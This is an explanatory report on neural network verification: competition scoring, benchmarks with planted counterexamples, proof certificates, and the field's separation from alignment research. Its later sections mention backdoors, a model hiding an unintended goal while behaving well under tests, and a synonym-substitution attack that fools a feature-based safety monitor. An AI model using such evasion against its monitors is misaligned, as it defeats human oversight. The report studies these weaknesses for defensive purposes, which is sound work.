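Anyone can check a SAT verdict by running its counterexample through the network, but accepting an UNSAT verdict means trusting a large program. Even without rounding errors, a programming mistake, such as a wrong rule for one type of layer, can make a proof false. Developers can guard against such mistakes by testing the verifier on queries whose answers they already know. The verifier can also write out its reasoning for a much smaller program to check.

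### Replaying a counterexample

After the dispute over tolerances in 2025, VNN-COMP's organisers changed the rule for borderline counterexamples. In 2026, as Ladner and colleagues describe, they ran each submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. The input had to lie inside the input set, with no tolerance. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the tool that submitted the input got full points and every tool that had answered UNSAT got the penalty. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the submitting tool still got full points, but the tools that had answered UNSAT were not penalised.

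The new rule protects correct proofs, but a SAT verdict can still earn credit when the property is true. For example, the property y < 2.00005 is true for the two-neuron network, but a proof and the supposed counterexample (1, 0) would both earn full points.

The 2026 report counts 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These figures combine wrong verdicts with SAT verdicts that lacked a valid counterexample, so they don't show how many false proofs each tool produced.

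### Tests with known answers

Comparing tools can expose a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample, so the competition's usual check missed Marabou's false proofs on the vision transformer benchmark in 2023.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore planted counterexamples in the networks they trained. They used random data with 10, 25 or 75 input values and two classes. They made each counterexample by moving every coordinate of an input up or down by at least 98 per cent of the permitted ε, which puts it close to one corner of the box around that input. With 25 input values the box has about 34 million corners, so an attack is unlikely to find the right one by chance.

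The training had two conflicting aims. One part of the loss pushed the network to misclassify the planted input, but only until the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. The other part trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the box, using up to 300 recent attack perturbations at each step. When Zhou and colleagues trained one of the architectures with only the newest perturbation, no counterexample stayed hidden.

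The benchmark includes a planted counterexample only if strong attacks found no violation in its input box. One attack made 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The benchmark also has 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every answer is SAT.

The following numbers of false proofs are calculated from the paper's percentages:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
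|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that the step between pooling windows always equals the size of a window. When it didn't, auto_LiRPA returned wrong bounds without an error message. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected its interaction with Gurobi here too.

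Producing no false proofs on SoundnessBench is fairly weak evidence that a verifier is sound. On the average-pooling and tanh networks, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved none of the ordinary instances, so they had little chance to produce a false proof.

Zhou and colleagues also planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the verifier discard a random share of the new subproblems at every step. The benchmark exposed this only when the share reached 38 to 45 per cent, depending on the network and the tool, so a verifier that skipped a third of its subproblems would have passed. The likely reason is that every split creates two subproblems. If a third are discarded, an average of 1.33 remain per split, so the search keeps growing until time runs out and the verifier never claims a proof.

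Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark had a counterexample. Any UNSAT answer therefore probably meant a bug, but a team that knew this could have avoided all penalties by never answering UNSAT.

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, takes its known answers from logic. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 exactly when they satisfy the formula. The second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. One function that detects such an input with two neurons is

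ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

which is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. A counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The benchmark tests only fully connected ReLU networks and could not have revealed the pooling bug.

VNN-COMP's organisers plan to explore using known answers in the scoring. That would help with SoundnessBench, because other tools rarely find its hidden counterexamples.

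Developers can also test the bounds directly by running random inputs through the network and checking that every neuron's value lies within its bounds. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes such a check. The check can reveal a wrong rule for a layer even if the final verdict is right.

### What a second verifier can show

If two verifiers contradict each other, replaying the counterexample usually shows which one is right. If both answer UNSAT, their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent they are. Suppose each tool gives a false proof on one query in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one query in a million. If half of each tool's mistakes come from shared code, both are wrong on at least one query in 2,000.

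α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are therefore a poor pair for cross-checking, and SuperSimple also relies on auto_LiRPA. At least six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition can use Gurobi. PyRAT and nnenum are better partners for α,β-CROWN, because they enclose sets of values with different geometric methods.

Independent verifiers still read the same ONNX and VNN-LIB files, so if the user has reversed an inequality, they will all give the same answer to the wrong query. The official VNN-LIB 2.0 parsers should help verifiers interpret files more consistently, but a bug in one parser could now affect several verifiers.

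### A certificate for one branch

A proof certificate lets the user trust a small checking program instead of the verifier. For a set of linear constraints that contradict each other, the certificate is a list of multipliers. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists.

Take the branch of the two-neuron query where both neurons are on. There y = 2x₁, and a counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2, then adding them, gives

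y + 2 ≥ 2x₁ + 2.5

Since y = 2x₁, this reduces to 2 ≥ 2.5, which is false. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the certificate.

The checker only multiplies and adds, so as long as it is correct, it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug had produced the multipliers 1 and 1, the result would be x₁ ≥ 1.5. That is not a contradiction by itself, so the checker would reject the certificate.

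Such certificates can also be short. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), a contradiction in d dimensions can always be proved with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers.

### From branches to a whole proof

Marabou stores multipliers only for the equations, and the checker works out the ones for the bounds. With a₁ = h₁ − z₁ and a₂ = h₂ − z₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the ReLUs, the equations in the example are:

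1. x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
2. x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
3. z₁ − h₁ + a₁ = 0
4. z₂ − h₂ + a₂ = 0
5. h₁ + h₂ − y = 0

For each leaf of the search tree, the checker multiplies each equation by its stored number and adds the results. The sum must equal 0 for any solution. The checker then finds the largest value the sum can take within the bounds, using upper bounds for variables with positive coefficients and lower bounds for the others. If that value is below 0, the leaf contains no counterexample.

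| Leaf | Multipliers | Sum of the equations | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off (h₁ = 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | h₁ + h₂ − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| First on, second off (a₁ = 0, h₂ = 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | x₁ + x₂ + a₁ + h₂ − y | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both on (a₁ = a₂ = 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2x₁ + a₁ + a₂ − y | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The calculation for the first leaf uses h₂ ≤ 2, which is not one of the query's original bounds, so the proof needs a lemma. Equation 2 gives z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, and a ReLU's output can't exceed a positive upper bound on its input. Marabou records such a lemma when it uses a ReLU to tighten a bound.

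The checker also has to confirm that the leaves cover every case. It goes through the tree from the root and checks that each split has one branch with the neuron on and one with it off.

The test for a single leaf takes only a few lines of Python:

```
from fractions import Fraction

def leaf_closed(w, A, low, up):
    total = Fraction(0)
    for j in range(len(up)):
        c = sum(w[i] * A[i][j] for i in range(len(w)))
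        total += c * (up[j] if c > 0 else low[j])
    return total < 0
```

Here `w` contains the multipliers, `A` the coefficients of the equations, and `low` and `up` the bounds in that leaf. If all of these are integers or fractions, the test involves no rounding.

### Proofs from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. In their ACAS Xu experiments, producing the proofs added an average overhead of 5.7 per cent, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query.

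Their checker was a C++ program that could itself contain bugs and rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. They proved that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. They thought proving the same about Marabou itself would be close to infeasible because it is so large and complex. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and on average took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking.

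Proofs can also contain many lemmas that are unnecessary for the contradiction at any leaf. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes them by working backwards from a leaf. It keeps only the lemmas that the contradiction depends on, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on until it reaches the original constraints and the splits.

This also shows which splits matter. In the table, the contradiction in the first leaf depends only on the first neuron being off, so no counterexample can have that neuron off. In α,β-CROWN, BICCOS derives cuts from the same kind of information, but here the information comes with a proof.

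Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built the verifier *Picid* around this idea. A SAT solver, a program for logical formulas, chooses which neurons are on or off, and Marabou looks for a contradiction among the linear constraints. If Marabou finds one, the minimised proof gives the SAT solver a new clause that rules out other combinations with the same contradiction. Picid writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that already has several checkers. It can also write proofs when several processor cores share a query, but it supports only ReLU networks.

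These are its results on one core, with times averaged over the UNSAT queries that all the compared methods solved:

| Benchmark | Queries | UNSAT verdicts | Valid proofs | Proofs with holes | Invalid proofs | Solving (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 0 | 256 | 173 |
| cersyve | 20 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 90 | 80 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 249 | 203 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 50 |
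| MNIST, fully connected | 540 | 212 | 204 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 9 |

A hole is a step for which Picid could not find multipliers that passed its own test. A proof with a hole is incomplete, but the user can see which step remains unproved.

Of the 568 UNSAT verdicts, 510 (90 per cent) came with a complete and valid proof. Most of the others had no checked proof, either because Picid settled the query during preprocessing, for which it writes no proof, or because the checker ran out of time or memory. The checker finished checking 514 proofs, and 99.2 per cent of them were valid. The paper reports more than 99.9 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.

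The failures show why certificates are useful. On one cersyve query, Picid wrongly answered UNSAT, while Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in Picid's proof showed which parts of the search could contain the mistake. The checker also rejected the proofs of two other cersyve queries that only Picid had reported as UNSAT.

Producing certificates still makes verification much slower. With 16 cores and a limit of 30 minutes per query, Picid proved 267 safeNLP properties. With a limit of 20 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 433 on the 2025 competition's benchmark of the same size.

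A proof starts from the constraints Marabou has built, so it doesn't cover a mistake in reading the ONNX or VNN-LIB file. Users of Vehicle can't yet import such proofs into a larger argument about a whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) leaves that to future work.

### Less detailed proofs

NeuralSAT can also write proofs, but with much less detail. According to Isac and colleagues, its checker has to call a mixed-integer programming solver repeatedly to fill in the missing steps. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster than Picid, but technical problems prevented them from generating NeuralSAT's proofs and comparing the tools. The user also has to trust the solver, and Zombori and colleagues showed that rounding can cause such solvers to return wrong results.

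For larger networks, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that the simplified network covers every output the original can produce. In the two-neuron example, one could prove that y stays below 3.1 by replacing the network with x₁ + 2, then proving that x₁ + 2 never exceeds 3 and that y never exceeds x₁ + 2. The implementation combines Marabou with CORA and is still a work in progress.

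### Why bound propagation is harder to certify

The expression x₁ + 2 is CROWN's upper bound on y, so bound propagation can in principle produce certificates too. For a ReLU network, each bound is a weighted sum of linear inequalities, which come from the lines around each ReLU, the split constraints and the limits of the input box.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the conditions for checking such a bound. If the constraints are Ax ≤ b and the claim is that g·x never exceeds a limit c, the multipliers λ must satisfy

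λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ, λᵀb ≤ c

Numbers computed on a graphics processor will usually satisfy the middle condition only approximately. Every slope α between 0 and 1 and every multiplier β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a checker could solve this problem by reading the stored values as exact fractions and recomputing the bound from them.

The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. In the example, the upper line z/2 + 1 is valid only if z is between −2 and 2, so the limits on every hidden neuron need their own certificates. With neuron splitting, the checker could usually verify these limits once, but with input splitting it would have to verify new ones for every box.

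The certificates would also be large. β-CROWN needed about 208,000 subproblems on average for the CIFAR-10 queries in its 2021 evaluation. If half of these are leaves, and each leaf stores a 4-byte number for each of 5,000 neurons, the proof of one query would take up about 2 gigabytes. Checking it in exact arithmetic would lose most of the speed gained from the graphics processor.

Sigmoids, sines and products add another difficulty, because the checker needs a proof that the lines enclose each curve. Picid's developers plan to extend their proofs to incomplete methods and other nonlinear functions.

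### What a competition would need

Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. SAT solvers already commonly produce proofs, but requiring them from neural network verifiers now would exclude almost every participant. Marabou and Picid, which produce proofs, did not enter in 2026, and NeuralSAT is the only entrant that Isac and colleagues mention as producing them.

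The organisers would first need a proof format that suits both linear programming and bound propagation, and a checker that all teams trust. They would also need enough memory and time to check the proofs. Isac and colleagues allowed 64 gigabytes of memory for checking, twice as much as for solving, and on safeNLP checking took more than twice as long as solving. The organisers would also have to decide how to score a proof with missing steps, and what to do about networks with functions that no checker supports.

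An optional ranking for certified results on small ReLU benchmarks, such as ACAS Xu and safeNLP, would be a realistic start. Tools could then lose points for a false proof even if nobody had found a counterexample.

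## Why is this community small and separate from mainstream alignment work?

The community is small compared with the one that verifies ordinary software, although it grew in 2026. It is also mostly separate from mainstream alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, today mainly large language models, act as their developers intend. But some researchers work in both fields, and several 2026 papers apply verification methods to parts of language models.

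### How small is it?

The easiest measure of the community's size is the number of tools ranked at VNN-COMP, which was seven in 2023, eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and 13 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 34 different people on the 2026 teams. Kaulen and colleagues list 23 on the 2025 teams, 15 of whom took part again in 2026.

Largely the same people also run the competition and write about the field. The 2026 report has nine authors, of whom six belong to competing teams and seven also wrote the 2025 report. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) has 11 authors, including developers of Marabou, PyRAT and NNV, and the people behind VNN-LIB and two of the competition's benchmarks.

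These counts are lower limits. They leave out Marabou's team, most benchmark proposers and most researchers who work on certified training.

SV-COMP, the competition for ordinary software verifiers, is much larger. These are the figures for 2026, with those for SV-COMP from Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*:

| | VNN-COMP | SV-COMP |
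|---|---|---|
| Edition | 7th | 15th |
| Verifiers with an active team | 13 | 43 |
| Countries | 6 | 12 |
| Verification tasks | 3,618 | 38,133 |

SV-COMP is about twice as old as VNN-COMP, so part of the gap between them may close with time. SV-COMP also gets more of its problems from industry. One category has 836 tasks from an Intel software module, and Huawei offered 5,000 euros in prizes for another.

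The two communities have started to share problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 verification tasks, written in plain C in SV-COMP's format, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and tests eight software verifiers on them.

The community's mailing list, *vnn-list*, also suggests the field is small. It had 27 conversations between April 2019 and February 2026, mostly calls for papers or participation. This is weak evidence, because participants discuss the competition's rules and benchmarks on GitHub instead.

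### How separate is it?

VNN-COMP takes place at the Symposium on AI Verification, alongside a long-established conference on computer-aided verification. The researchers also publish at machine learning conferences, so the community is not cut off from machine learning in general. NeuralSAT's developers, for example, list papers at NeurIPS and CVPR, two of the largest.

The community's money comes mostly from defence and general science budgets. In the 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues acknowledge research funding from the US Air Force, the US National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation. SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computation. Most of PyRAT's developers work at the French institute CEA-List. None of these organisations mainly supports alignment research, but the acknowledgements do not cover every team's funding, so some teams may have support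 from alignment funders.

The users are different as well. Of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe in detail, nine concern aircraft, road vehicles, robots, other control systems or power grids, and only one, safeNLP, concerns language. Collins Aerospace proposed one of the nine, a set of networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. It says it did so because aviation authorities have to approve new products that use machine learning. Developers of language models usually release them without comparable approval.

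The two communities share some people. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex and Marabou and opened the mailing list, co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a well-known proposal for formal guarantees in AI safety, with 16 others. Another co-author, Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon, helped propose a VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots.

The verification community also considers its work AI safety. VNN-COMP's website uses that phrase to describe the competition's purpose and invites people from the "safe AI" and "trustworthy AI" fields to take part. But verification researchers use "safety" for problems such as a collision-avoidance network giving wrong advice, while alignment researchers use it for problems such as a general-purpose system pursuing the wrong goal.

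Venues, funders and users show where researchers work and who pays them, but counts of citations and job moves would be better evidence of how much the two fields read each other's papers or hire each other's students.

### Scale

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP's ViT benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion, nearly ten million times as many. The α,β-CROWN team kept the benchmark's networks small because transformers are hard to verify. The networks have two or three layers with three attention heads, and use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the benchmark's pre-filtered queries unsettled in 2025.

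Some benchmarks contain much larger networks, but parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the largest network | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values |
| cGAN (image generation) | 68 million | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 67 million | 2 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| ViT | 76,000 | 3,072 |

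Input splitting works with two or five inputs, even if the network is large. It doesn't work for a language model, which turns every token (a word or part of a word) into hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Memory is another obstacle. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters and 3,072 hidden neurons per token in each of its feed-forward layers. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each of these layers has about 3 million neurons. A full matrix of coefficients between two layers of that size would take up 38 terabytes. A verifier can compute the matrix in parts to save memory, but this doesn't reduce the amount of computation. A language model's many attention layers also loosen the bounds.

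*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a more general argument. The number of texts of up to n tokens grows exponentially with n. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. To prove that a property holds for all of them, a verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs would have to try every one in the worst case.

This argument doesn't apply directly to α,β-CROWN or Marabou, which use the network's weights and can cover infinitely many inputs with a single bound. But a region containing every possible text would be so large that the bounds would almost certainly prove nothing. The paper's answer is to verify only sets of texts with a structure that a program can exploit, such as all texts that follow a given pattern.

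Frontier models are too large to verify whole with these tools, but size doesn't explain why alignment researchers rarely use the tools on the small models they often study for other purposes.

### Specification

Nobody knows how to write "honest" as a condition on a network's outputs. A language model outputs a score for each possible next token, so a user could write a property requiring that a particular token never gets the highest score after a given prompt. But whether a statement is honest depends on what it means and on whether the model represents it as true, and neither appears among the output scores.

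Nobody can define "cat" in terms of pixels either, so local robustness queries start from a correctly labelled photograph. The same method works for text, for example by replacing words with synonyms. But it proves only that the answer stays the same, so a model that gives the same dishonest answer each time would pass.

Another option is to train a second network to judge honesty, and then to prove that it approves every answer the first network gives. This proof doesn't rule out dishonest answers that the judge wrongly approves. If the judge approves one dishonest answer in a thousand, a model that gives only those wrongly approved answers still satisfies the property.

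Faster hardware would help with scale but not with specification, so specification is the more basic obstacle for questions about honesty or intentions. For narrower questions, such as whether two parts of a model compute nearly the same thing, users can already write down an exact property, and scale is the main limit.

### Threat models, entry cost and incentives

In most verification queries, the assumed threat is in the input, such as sensor noise or pixels changed by an attacker. Alignment researchers also worry that the network itself may have learned a goal its developers did not intend, while behaving well in every situation that resembles the tests. A proof about small boxes around test inputs would not reveal this, because the bad behaviour could begin outside the boxes. Some verification research does address problems in the network itself, such as deliberately hidden backdoors.

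The effort of learning the tools is probably a smaller part of the explanation, since vibecheck came second in 2026 with a team of two. A bigger deterrent for newcomers who want to study current language models is that the existing tools give no useful verdict on these models, however well someone learns to use them.

Academic incentives may help keep the fields apart. A verification team can show progress by solving more instances of known benchmarks, which the teams largely choose themselves. A team that spends a year on language models may gain nothing in the benchmark rankings. Alignment researchers have the opposite incentive, because they can learn little about the systems they worry about from results on a network with a few thousand parameters. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

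There are signs of change. Ladner and colleagues' bibliography includes *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by NeuralSAT's developers about verifying large GPT models.

### The debate about formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues for guarantees by comparing AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical, so they should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety.

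Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. α,β-CROWN and Marabou could be candidates for the verifier, and the Lyapunov proofs for controllers already have all three parts on a small scale.

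The proposal doesn't necessarily require a proof about a huge network. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote it, had argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI could write software together with a proof that the software is safe. People would then need to trust only the program that checks the proof. Scale matters much less in this version, because nobody has to verify the system that wrote the software.

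Andrew Dickson objected to such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main point is that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. A strong guarantee about the world would also need an accurate model of it and accurate measurements of its current state. He thinks both are out of reach for the most serious threats, such as those involving biology.

The VNN-COMP benchmark lsnc shows this problem on a small scale. It concerns the stability of a quadrotor controller, but uses a small network trained to imitate the equations of flight in place of the equations themselves. A proof on this benchmark covers the controller together with that network, so it may not apply if the real quadrotor moves differently than the network predicts.

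Supporters can reply that engineers always use simplified models, whether of a bridge or an aircraft, then measure the error and add a safety margin. The framework also requires developers to state their world model openly, so that others can criticise it. This argument is good for a quadrotor, because tests can measure the model's error. It is much weaker for a system that talks to millions of people, because no one has a model of human behaviour with a known margin of error.

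Dickson's objection therefore counts against guarantees that an AI system will cause no catastrophe of any kind. It is much weaker against guarantees about a specific component with a clear task. Supporters sometimes defend guarantees in general by citing narrow ones, such as those for verified software, but these examples don't show that the broad guarantees are achievable.

Researchers also disagree about methods. One way to get guarantees is to give a network a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change when its input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* rejects this for language models because the bound depends on distances between word vectors, while the task is about discrete text, and because the bound gets looser with each layer. A small constant also prevents the sharp attention that a model needs to pick out one relevant word among many.

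A safety case is a weaker alternative to proof. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about safety cases for frontier AI, cites both the guaranteed-safety proposal and Google DeepMind's safety framework. A proof about one component could be part of the evidence in a safety case.

### Compact proofs from interpretability

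Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of alignment research, tries to explain a network's internal computations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs. Their models were transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of K numbers.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. With ten numbers it takes more than 10¹⁸. Suppose a researcher finds that the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it. The researcher can use this explanation in a proof by checking how much more attention the model gives one number than another, which involves only 64² = 4,096 pairs, and then bounding the effect of whatever the explanation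 leaves out.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. A program uses the model's weights and the explanation to prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high limit with little computation, while a wrong or incomplete one gives a looser limit or a longer proof, so the method can also grade explanations.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and a worst-case proof must cover the case where all the unexplained errors add up in the same direction. If each of ten steps can increase a quantity by an unexplained 10 per cent, the total can be wrong by up to 159 per cent. Random, independent errors would partly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 32 per cent. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace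 worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. That could scale better, but it would give up the kind of guarantee that α,β-CROWN and Marabou provide.

The models had no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation, both of which are standard in language models. Gross and colleagues also say that the proofs gave them no new kind of insight into the models. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work that uses the method, including a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues.

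### Verifying parts of GPT-2

In September 2026, two papers applied verification methods to real language models. One, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), comes from the group behind the verifier CORA and examines the simplified networks that interpretability researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the numbers that pass between two layers, and a transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer. Both use a small number of active "features", which researchers label with phrases such as "workplace culture".

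Ladner and Althoff first attacked these labels by paraphrasing the input. In their example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates features for that topic, but when one word is replaced with a synonym, the strongest features are about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relies on the features would block the first sentence and allow the second.

They measured how many of the 20 strongest features remained after a change in wording. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, at the layer with the worst result, about eight or nine remained after a one-word change and about two after a complete rephrasing. For Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, about 15 remained after the same one-word test.

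Next they used verification to measure how far the stand-in can differ from the part it replaces. They built one network that runs both and subtracts one output from the other, then looked for the smallest δ that no output exceeds in absolute value.

For example, suppose a researcher explains the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) as 2·ReLU(x₁). The explanation is exact wherever |x₁| ≥ |x₂|, so tests near the x₁ axis would find no error. At (0, 1), however, the network gives 1 and the explanation gives 0. This is the largest difference anywhere in the square [−1, 1]², so δ is 1.

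For a language model, the input set has to contain the paraphrases. For each word, Ladner and Althoff use the smallest convex region that encloses the vectors for the word and its synonyms. An attack then gives a lower limit on δ, and the verifier gives an upper limit.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven δ was typically below 1, which is about how much paraphrasing changes the model's own activations. Autoencoders at later layers were less faithful. Attacks also found larger differences there, so weakness in the verifier can't be the whole explanation. Training the autoencoder with bounds in its objective, as in certified training, lowered the proven δ at layer 6 by about 90 per cent.

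Even after this training, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain active. The language model itself may be part of the cause, since its next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the one-word paraphrases.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. The verifiers can't yet propagate the set of paraphrases through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran perturbed inputs through it and enclosed the values that reached each layer. Each proof holds for the enclosed set, but some inputs in the original region may produce values outside it.

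The other paper, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tries to prove that findings about how a model processes a single input hold for all nearby inputs. It reports results for the first two attention layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and for one layer of GPT-2 medium. The test on the first layer used five text samples, with 480 queries in total, and took about a second per sample.

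In the same paper, CROWN gave better results than plain intervals on small models but worse ones on GPT-2, so a bound propagation method's ranking on small benchmarks may not carry over to language models.

### safeNLP and verified filters

A verified classifier could also work as a filter in front of a language model that nobody can verify, as the proposal for VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark suggests. The benchmark has two classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other recognises medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could do harm.

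The proposers prepared the queries as follows:

1. They took sentences of the kind the classifier should recognise and produced variants with the same meaning. Some changed letters or words, and a language model rephrased whole sentences.
2. Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, turned each variant into a vector, which has 30 numbers in the benchmark.
3. For each original sentence, they took the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its variants.
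4. The property is that the classifier recognises every point in the box.

Each classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs, and its 4,226 parameters are few enough for complete verification. In α,β-CROWN's 2025 results, the property held for only 40 per cent of the queries, although the proposers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes.

A proof covers every point in the box, but the box doesn't exactly match the set of real sentences. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and two variants were at (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2). The box would then run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. If a user writes a new variant that lands at (0.35, 0.3), the proof doesn't cover it. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, or a sentence with a different meaning, and a counterexample at such a point would not matter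 in practice.

Recognising the question "Are you a robot?" is also only part of the task, because the chatbot still has to answer truthfully. The simplest solution is for the filter to trigger a fixed reply without involving the language model.

| Work | What it proves | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | A minimum accuracy at finding the largest of K numbers | One-layer transformers |
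| Ladner and Althoff | A maximum error for networks that stand in for part of a model | Single layers, mainly of GPT-2 |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | That findings about attention hold for nearby inputs | Single attention layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium |
| safeNLP | That a classifier recognises every point in a box around a sentence's variants | 4,226 parameters |

### What does the separation cost?

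The separation probably does little harm to the safety of the largest models at present. Closer cooperation would not produce a proof about a whole frontier model, because the tools can't handle one and nobody can state the most important properties.

The harm from this separation is clearer in interpretability. Ladner and Althoff write that researchers usually evaluate stand-in networks only on ordinary data, although adversarial examples have been known for a decade. Verification researchers routinely look for the worst case, and their attacks are useful even where a proof is impossible. If a single synonym can mislead a safety monitor, that is a practical problem, and a simple attack is enough to find it.

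Alignment researchers who start to rely on proofs could also repeat old mistakes, such as ignoring rounding errors, reversing an inequality or trusting a verifier that has a bug. If a developer's safety case includes a formal proof, someone has to check for all of these.

The verification community misses problems that matter to a large and growing field. Only one of its benchmarks is about language, and the networks in it are tiny even compared with those in the other benchmarks. The subtraction networks that Ladner and Althoff built would make a good addition. They come from real language models and have an exact property to verify, and at least some verifiers can handle a single layer. An interpretability researcher could propose such a benchmark without writing a verifier.
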